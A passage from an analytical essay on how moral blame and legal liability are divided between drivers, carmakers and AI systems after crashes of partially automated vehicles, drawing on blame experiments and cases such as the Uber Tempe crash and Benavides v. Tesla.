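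The same person has to have both kinds of understanding, and in the lane change there could easily be nobody who does. The engineers know the software is poor at detecting single headlights, but they assume the driver will deal with motorcycles because she is legally responsible. The driver knows she is responsible, but she thinks the car detects motorcycles as well as it detects lorries. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern with programmers and military commanders, and say it arguably leaves a responsibility gap.

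That conclusion seems too quick. Engineers who know about a dangerous limit and merely assume that drivers can compensate for it have been careless by ordinary standards, whether or not they feel responsible, so they are to blame even though the tracing condition fails. Conversely, a system may respond to the right reasons in all but a tiny share of cases, under a chief engineer who understands it and accepts that she will have to answer for it, and still hit a motorcyclist through no fault of hers.

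The theory is therefore more useful to designers than to people assigning blame after a crash. A carmaker can use it to identify two questions to settle before selling the car: whether the car would stay in its lane for this motorcycle, and who both knows the answer and accepts responsibility for it. Having a driver in the seat doesn't settle either question. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a commander can have full meaningful control of a weapon while deliberately using it for an unlawful attack.

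### When failing to intervene is a fault

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, examine the driver's responsibility, assuming that automated cars will crash less than average human drivers. If drivers could reduce deaths further by watching the road and stepping in, that is a strong moral reason to require them to do so, even though they could then no longer nap on the way home or send an empty car to park. A driver who then fails to step in can deserve blame, as a lifeguard can for not entering the water.

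Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold that the driver has a duty to intervene only when she could reasonably be expected to see the danger coming and react in time. If she has only half a second, she has no such duty, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

A driver can also make intervention impossible for herself. If she was watching a film and looked up too late, it is no defence that she had only half a second left to react, since her responsibility traces back to her decision to watch it. The proper test is what an attentive driver could have done. If an attentive driver would have stopped the car in time, she is to blame for the motorcyclist's injuries. Otherwise, she is to blame only for watching the film. Similarly, a driver who notices that she is too tired to supervise has a duty to stop or take a break, even if she can no longer react well.

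Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that a driver's duty to stay alert and intervene can remain legitimate as automated cars improve. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. Someone who drives 13,000 km a year would take more than a century to cover that distance. If automated cars do better still, the driver would have to stay alert for an event that she will probably never see. She might also cause crashes by intervening when nothing was wrong. They accept that evidence could prove them wrong, and that the duty is legitimate as long as it reduces accidents.

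If people generally cannot intervene in time, a legal duty to intervene wrongs the drivers who are convicted of breaching it. Convicting a driver publicly blames her inattention for an injury, which is false if she never had a real chance to prevent it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this a form of defamation, which is worse when it comes from the state. They do not object in the same way to making her contribute to the cost, because she can be made to pay without being accused of anything.

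Their cars drive themselves fully, whereas the woman behind the lorry has a level 2 car that she is supposed to supervise. The same test applies. Regulators could put ordinary drivers in the car on a test track, have it start a lane change towards a fast motorcycle after the usual notice, and count how many stop it. If nearly all of them do, it is fair to blame the few who don't bother to look. If most attentive drivers fail, they have a formal duty that they can't realistically meet. Results in between are harder to judge. In Victor's experiment most drivers avoided the obstacle, so avoiding it was clearly possible, but a mistake made by more than a quarter of attentive people is weak evidence of bad character.

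If the duty lapses, somebody still has to pay for the motorcyclist's treatment. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would not put the whole burden on manufacturers, because heavy liability might delay cars that save lives, but they would keep manufacturers liable for known defects they left unrepaired. Users have a reason to pay because they all knowingly expose others to some risk. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject making the user of the crashed car pay alone, because she did what every other user did and had worse luck. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps in proportion to the distance they drive.

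Nyholm points out that many people would find a tax a poor substitute for punishing somebody. That is probably true, but it justifies giving the motorcyclist an explanation as well as money, not finding someone to blame. A more practical worry is that a flat charge would make the customers of careful manufacturers pay for the crashes of careless ones. Insurers could avoid this by charging more for models that crash more often, which would also give manufacturers a reason to fix them.

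## Why blame falls on the person who could have intervened

A driver who has only half a second to stop her car from changing lanes does not deserve blame for the collision, but people may blame her anyway. Journalists, police officers and jurors judge a crash knowing how it ended and that somebody was behind the wheel. Researchers have studied whether these judgments are too harsh, but their results conflict, partly because they ask different questions in experiments that look alike.

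### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when a system she barely controlled goes wrong. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the human's expense.

In Elish's explanation, engineers give the machine the routine work and leave the human to step in when it fails, which is the hardest moment and comes after long periods with little practice. The rules leave responsibility where it was before. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly,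 only the pilot can officially have failed. Journalists also write most about an accident in the first days, when they know what the operator did but not what the designers did.

In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Brazil to France. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning then misled the crew, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators also criticised the warnings and the training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing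 them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish finds the same pattern after the Uber crash in Tempe. Within days the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

Elish claims that people *misattribute* responsibility, so the claim depends on how much the operator could have done. The Air France pilots are a weak example, because Elish accepts that they could still have recovered the plane more than a minute after the trouble began. They deserved some of the blame, and the coverage was wrong mostly because it left out everyone else. The operators at Three Mile Island are a better example, because their instrument readings were wrong.

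Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The public heard about the overdoses almost two years after the first one, after investigators had traced them to the software. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the machine had clearly failed to do what its makers intended. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the operator knew there was a problem and the machine performed as designed.

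The 737 MAX crashes meet all these conditions. They were sudden and public, the crews knew something was wrong, and the software did what Boeing had designed it to do. Some early commentators faulted the pilots, but after the second crash most of the blame went to Boeing. So the conditions are not sufficient, perhaps because two similar crashes within five months made pilot error much less convincing.

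### Two drivers and one dead pedestrian

Elish chose which accidents to discuss, so they cannot show how often people treat operators unfairly. Experiments can test this more directly. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge a crash in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a human or a machine. The backup monitored the main driver and could override its actions. A machine with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a human with a machine backup resembles Toyota's Guardian, which corrects the driver's mistakes.

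In one story, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly steered into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, both from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), lists the averages for the 786 participants in study 1.

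| Main driver | Backup driver | Wrong intervention: main | Wrong intervention: backup | Missed intervention: main | Missed intervention: backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

When only the backup made a mistake, participants blamed it about as much whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less if the other driver was human. As main driver, its blame score was 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it behaved the same way in both cases.

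A human backup who missed the main driver's mistake got almost the same blame score whether the main driver was a machine (73) or another human (74). The crumple-zone metaphor suggests instead that the human takes on the blame that the machine escapes. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could blame the machine less without blaming the human more, and that is roughly what they did. Having the last chance to act also mattered little. Across the five studies, backup drivers did not consistently get more blame than main drivers for a missed intervention.

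Study 2, with 779 participants, added cars with a single driver. A machine driving alone received a blame score of 76 for hitting the pedestrian, compared with 60 when it was the main driver with a human backup and 49 when it was the backup to a human.

The size of the effect varied a lot. When both drivers erred, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine in studies 1 and 2, which recruited participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The gap was under 4 points in study 3, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian or five. In study 4, 375 Mechanical Turk workers read the story as a newspaper article, and the gap was 11 points. When YouGov showed the same kind of article to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap shrank to 2.6 points.

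Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with carmakers, and that federal regulators might therefore need to set safety standards for cars with shared control. A 2.6-point effect is a weak reason for federal standards, though there may be good ones, and the representative sample resembles a jury pool more closely than the Mechanical Turk sample does. The direction of the effect is better supported, since it held in 33 of 40 demographic groups.

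The participants also knew that the crashes were invented, and they saw none of the distressing detail shown to real jurors. More importantly for the woman behind the lorry, the stories did not vary how long the backup driver had to react. The experiments therefore show how people divide blame between two drivers who both failed, but not whether they excuse a human who had no real chance to intervene.

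### Studies in which the machine gets more blame

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to have found the opposite. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people read stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash, and they blamed a machine more than a human for the same mistake. They also assigned less blame when the situation was more difficult. In the larger study, blame for drivers of both kinds averaged about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

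The difference in design explains much of the disagreement. Each of these stories has only one driver, whereas Awad and colleagues found that people were lenient towards the machine when a human shared the driving and had also made a mistake. A smaller conflict remains, because a human driving alone and a machine driving alone both scored 76 in their study 2. The machine therefore received no extra blame even in the comparison most like Franklin's.

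The details of the stories may explain the rest. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, automated vehicles got more blame than human drivers in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, human drivers got far more blame, which a follow-up experiment attributed to how much better a human driver could have foreseen the incident. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, by Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, found that automated vehicles got more blame when the story left out the details of the accident, and concluded that people care about how much effort a driver made to prevent it. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), found that participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, with no difference between humans and machines.

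People probably fill gaps in a story with their own ideas about what humans and machines can do. If so, they have no general bias for or against machines. Someone who hears only that a self-driving car hit a motorcycle may assume that the car's sensors should have detected it. Someone who also hears that a woman was supervising the car may assume that she should have seen the motorcycle.

### Sharing work with an AI

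Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how people divide responsibility when they don't know which member of a team made a mistake. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two members. In some versions, they imagined being the human on the team.

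| The team's mistake | Whose share | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | The participant's | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information (study 2) | An employee's | 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | The participant's | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | An employee's | 64 | 55 |
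| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | The participant's | 56 | 45 |

People assigned the human more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, even if that meant accepting more themselves. The proposed cause is perceived autonomy. People think of an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one who was free to question the decision. In study 2, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 points separating the two kinds of team. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, and some may have justified their answer by rating the human as freer. Neither a threat to people's self-worth nor their beliefs about the AI's mental abilities explained the effect.

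The slider limits what these results can show. Participants could not assign responsibility to the bank or to the company that supplied the AI, so every point taken from the AI had to go to the human. The pedestrian experiments suggest that this matters, because they used separate ratings and the machine's score fell while the human's stayed about the same. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiments, the user also got less blame once the story included a developer. Participants who think that software cannot be responsible for anything have a good reason not to split responsibility equally, although Nyilasy and colleagues say that an unbiased participant would have done so.

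People who accept responsibility on a rating scale may not act on it. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research on when drivers would take back control from a self-driving car. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over.

Blame can also move to the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 American mock jurors divided fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told them that the law does not allow this and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company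 in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. In a scenario where criminals cloned a woman's voice to stage a fake kidnapping, for example, a juror could fault the victims for posting videos of her voice or for not checking the story.

If jurors treated the motorcyclist the same way, they might decide he was riding too fast and give him part of the blame they would have given the car. Under a rule that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, he would then receive less money. In the few American states with a strict contributory negligence rule, even a 1% share could leave him with no damages.

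### Doctors who overrule an AI

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice is using a veto, usually with more time to think than a driver has. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented such a decision to a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. An AI system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. Participants then judged the doctor as jurors might.

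In the experiment, when the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. This is unsurprising, since rejecting it meant departing from normal practice as well as from the AI's advice. But when the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard treatment got no similar reduction in risk. Following normal practice usually helps a doctor's defence, but overruling the AI seems to have cancelled that advantage.

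Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, had 1,334 mock jurors judge a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. When an AI had detected the bleeding, about 73% sided with the patient, compared with 56% when no AI was involved and 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79%, 65% and 64%. Jurors were much more likely to side with the patient when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, but an AI that also missed it gave the radiologist little or no reliable protection.

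A radiologist who mainly wants to avoid being sued is safest acting on everything the AI flags. If most of the flags are false alarms, many healthy patients will have further scans and perhaps biopsies. The hospital employs her partly to filter out those false alarms, but fear of blame discourages her from doing so. In the earlier calculation of when a veto is worth having, this fear would lead people to stop fewer correct actions, which is good, but also fewer wrong ones.

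The pedestrian experiments suggest the same for drivers. A human backup who wrongly overrode a machine scored 87, while one who failed to correct a machine's mistake scored 73, partly because the machine had also erred. But a driver who is unsure whether the car is making a mistake, and who cares only about what people will say later, has a reason to leave the controls alone. Few drivers would think this through in an emergency, but a hospital, airline or robotaxi company has time to do so when it writes instructions for its staff.

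Better information can reduce this pressure. When Bernstein and colleagues told mock jurors how often the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the bleeding case fell from 73% to about half. Hospitals could therefore help radiologists by recording false alarms, and radiologists could note why they dismissed a flag. A driver cannot write notes during a lane change, so her defence depends on the car's record of the warning it gave and the time she had to react.

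All these mock jurors read short summaries by themselves, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Real jurors' verdicts in driving cases have not always favoured the manufacturer.

### Bias or a fair judgement about supervisors

Part of the pattern is easy to defend. A supervisor who misses a mistake she had time to correct deserves blame, as does the driving instructor who is looking at his phone. It can also be fair to blame the manufacturer less when the car has a supervisor, because the company may reasonably expect her to catch some of the car's mistakes, while a company that sells a driverless car has nobody else to rely on. Awad and colleagues found similar ratings for the car and for the company that made it, so participants may have been judging the company when they rated the machine.

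This defence holds only if supervision is effective. If the company knows that attentive drivers often fail to step in, having a driver supervise does little to excuse its software's mistakes. A fair observer would then blame the driver less and the company more.

Some evidence suggests that people do not adjust blame enough when automation makes a person less able to intervene. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment on crashes in partially automated cars. Participants recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed her most. Their blame is hard to defend as a judgement about a supervisor's duties, because they accepted that she was less able to carry them out.

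People may even blame someone who has no way to intervene. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) compared people riding in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants held the driverless-car riders more responsible for the same injury to a pedestrian. They expected these riders to have foreseen what might happen if they used a driverless car, but did not think they had more control over it. The start-button argument relied on the same limited foresight.

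Hindsight probably makes this worse, because people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. People reviewing the collision know to look for a motorcycle in the woman's mirror, but she had also been watching the lorry, her speed and the message announcing the lane change.

A better experiment would vary the time available to intervene. Researchers could tell different groups that the driver had half a second, three seconds or ten seconds to stop the lane change, and ask them to rate her blame and the manufacturer's separately. If her rating fell sharply at half a second and the manufacturer's rose, people would be sensibly taking into account whether she had time to act. If her rating stayed around 73, they would be blaming her for being in the driver's seat, regardless of how much time she had.

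## How courts have divided fault between drivers and makers

Jurors and judges have also had to divide blame after real crashes, using a different legal test for each party. Injured people usually sue a driver for negligence and a carmaker for a defective product. In most American states, they can win the product claim without proving that anybody at the company was careless. If the driver and the maker both contributed to the harm, the jury can divide the loss between them by percentage, a rule called comparative fault. In a criminal case over a fatal crash, ordinary negligence is generally not enough, and prosecutors have to prove either gross negligence or recklessness (knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk).

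### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's 2019 report used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

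| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | The laser sensor detected her, and the software classed her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classed her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would stay in the next lane |
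| 1.5 s | The software classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The software classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez took hold of the wheel, which disengaged the system |
| 0 s | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

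Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died of her injuries.

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. They had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently and to give the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Uber therefore relied on Vasquez for emergency braking in the last 1.2 seconds, but its system did not alert her during the first second of that time.

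The alarm came too late for anyone to use the veto, but an operator watching the road could have used it earlier. Tempe police calculated that an attentive driver could have reacted 143 feet (44 metres) from Herzberg and stopped the car about 43 feet (13 metres) short of her. Vasquez had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. A television talent show was streaming on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. Because Vasquez chose to look away when an attentive operator could have stopped the car, she deserves some of the blame for the death.

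Uber also deserves some of the blame. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The company had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also disabled the car's emergency braking. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

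In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so she did not have to admit that she caused the death. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

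A prosecutor can show what one person did in five seconds more easily than what a company's managers knew over several months. That explains why Vasquez faced a charge and Uber did not, but it is not evidence that she was more to blame. Vasquez took a plea and Uber settled, so no jury compared her conduct with the company's.

### A red light in California

In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony case in the United States over a fatal crash involving a widely sold driver assistance system.

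At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the sensors had detected a hand on the wheel. The data also showed that nobody had touched the brake in the six minutes before the crash. Tesla did not yet sell a version of Autopilot that stopped for traffic lights, so the car was not malfunctioning when it drove through one. Road signs warned that the freeway was ending, and an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to slow down.

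Riad pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and in June 2023 the judge sentenced him to two years of probation. His case is simpler than Vasquez's, since he was driving his own car on a public road and had to stop at the light whether or not Autopilot was on. But he had a hand on the wheel, which shows that checking for one establishes little about a driver's attention. How much that check establishes became one of the main disputes in the next case.

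### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed on most of the facts, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The road was rural and mostly unlit, so the system limited its speed to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and went at 62 mph (100 km/h), then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

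The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. McGee drove straight through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but had not sounded an alarm or braked.

McGee had time to stop. He said he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, a distance the car covered in 11 seconds. He needed about 55 metres to stop with hard braking on a dry road, so he could have taken nine seconds to react. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later accepted that stopping at the sign was his job. But he had expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle.

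Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla's design had encouraged McGee to rely on the car. They alleged three defects.

The first was that drivers could use Autopilot on this road. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could still switch it on elsewhere. Cadillac already restricted its Super Cruise system to the roads it was meant for, and the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that Tesla and other carmakers add such limits. Tesla (2025) answered in a post-trial motion that, of the more than 70 models on sale in 2019 with driver assistance, only the Cadillac had this restriction, because its system was hands-free and built around maps.

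The second alleged defect was weak monitoring of the driver. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car turned off Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the final trip, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla replied that checking for hands on the wheel was normal in 2019, that only four cars used cameras to monitor the driver, and that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds before the crash.

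The third was the lack of automatic braking. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented this collision, because emergency braking systems reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. It said the Model S had detected the Tahoe in a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not brake. Braking for objects beside the road would also have caused more false alarms.

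A Florida jury can judge a design by what ordinary consumers expect or by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Under either test, it must consider what was technically possible when the company made the product. That rule helps Tesla most on braking, because one of the plaintiffs' experts had never firmly concluded that the system should have activated. It helps much less on driver monitoring, because the car already counted strikeouts and Tesla needed no new technology to keep Autopilot off for longer than it takes to shift into park and back.

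Tesla also argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, since he was speeding, not looking, and pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Judge Beth Bloom still decided in June 2025 that a jury should hear the case, because an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially. The plaintiffs had to prove only that a better system would probably have prevented the crash.

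Bloom dismissed two other claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The claim over misleading statements about Autopilot, such as a Tesla video saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", failed because the plaintiffs had not relied on those statements themselves. This reliance rule suits a customer who buys a bad product, but it prevents bystanders from suing over advertisements they never read, even if those advertisements led a driver to look away.

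### A third of $129 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm to Angulo at $70 million and the harm to Benavides's family at about $59 million, or $129 million in total. Tesla owes only its own share:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides Tesla's share of the compensation into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so Tesla owes about $243 million. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* refers to a $329 million verdict because it includes McGee's share of the compensation. The plaintiffs cannot collect that share from Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that they had sued McGee separately and settled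 with him. Autoblog reports that Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million.

Florida allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. A carmaker's conduct must amount to a disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a release from the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports the company, contrasts this award with the jury's finding that McGee was mainly responsible. The two are compatible because the percentages compare what each party contributed to this crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous feature to a million people could deserve punishment even if each crash were mostly the driver's fault.

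It is more doubtful whether Tesla behaved that badly. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), which also concerned a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019, a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages. It found no evidence that Tesla knew its system was likely to kill or seriously injure people, and described the system as state of the art. Bloom distinguished that case because the Benavides plaintiffs had evidence that investigators had warned Tesla, that another manufacturer had avoided the danger and that Tesla could have done so too. The difference is real, but Tesla complied with the standards of the time, and the punitive award looks like the weakest part of the judgment.

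In a decision made public in February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Florida's attorney general has filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek.

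The appeal judges could order a new trial or change the amount. The table applies the arguments in Tesla's post-trial motion to the jury's figures.

| If the judges accept that | Tesla would owe about |
| --- | --- |
| The judgment is correct | $243 million |
| Florida caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170 million |
| The US Constitution limits them to an amount equal to that share | $85 million |
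| Florida law allows no punitive damages here | $43 million |
| The car was not defective, or McGee was the only legal cause | Nothing |

The cap matters only if the judges calculate it after removing McGee's share of the compensation, because three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

### When an override removes a protection

McGee's foot on the accelerator is central to Tesla's defence. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, argues that no ordinary consumer expects a car to take back control from a driver who is steering and accelerating.

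This is persuasive about the speed but less so about the steering. A driver who tells his car to go faster is answerable for the extra speed, and a car that often refused would also be dangerous. But both sides accepted that Autopilot was still on to some degree as the car neared the junction. McGee had overridden its control of the speed by pressing the pedal no more than 20%, and the court recorded that the car went on steering, as Tesla had designed it to do.

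A partial override can mislead a driver about what the car is still doing. A little over a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. McGee would have had to read that message, remember it and understand that a car still keeping itself in its lane would not slow down for anything. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the separate emergency braking. It is unreasonable to expect a driver to have known something that engineers and lawyers could not agree on after years of litigation.

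A driver in Texas seems to have overridden the system more completely. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, went straight on at a junction where it had to turn right, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. This system is more capable than Autopilot but still requires a driver to supervise it. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

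Notebookcheck reports that the driver, Michael Butler, faces a manslaughter charge. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* says that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". It also says the NTSB found that he caused the crash, but the NTSB's findings are preliminary and the agency has not determined the probable cause.

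| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator | No more than 20% | 100% |
| Speed | 62 mph | Over 70 mph |
| What the driver said | He was reaching for his phone | He had passed out |
| State of the case | Jury verdict, under appeal | Criminal charge, investigation open |

The pedal data strongly suggest that Full Self-Driving did not choose the speed in Katy, but they don't show why Butler's foot was on the pedal. He may have wanted to go faster, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his leg pressing down. The reason matters because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness. A driver who floors the accelerator because he finds the software too slow has knowingly taken a risk, while one who faints without warning has not.

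Courts should therefore distinguish the act of overriding a system from the decision behind it. If a driver deliberately overrides a system and knows which protections he is giving up, he should answer for the result much as if he had been driving an ordinary car. If the design hides the loss of a protection, the maker should answer for that part of the result. Suppose the woman behind the lorry presses the accelerator to hurry a lane change, and this also stops the car from braking for a vehicle ahead. Unless the car had made that consequence clear, she chose only the extra speed and not the loss of braking.

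Omri Rachum-Twaig and Ronen Perl, in a legal proposal described by Mukherjee and colleagues, would treat the human in a partly automated car as a "supervisor" whose liability depends on whether the system gave her adequate alerts and information about the road. This approach would suit McGee's case fairly well. He would still bear much of the fault, because he didn't need an alert to know that he shouldn't search the floor while driving at 62 mph.

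A maker can't prevent every override, so courts also have to decide which ones the maker should have foreseen. Canellas and Haga describe a test used by American lawyers, under which a designer may be liable if scientists already knew of a systematic relationship between the kind of accident that happened and a precaution the designer did not take. They argue that driver assistance fails this test because the limits of human monitoring are known. But that reading could make every maker of a level 2 car liable for every inattentive driver, which would make the test too broad to be useful. Evidence about a particular product is a better basis for deciding what its maker should have foreseen.

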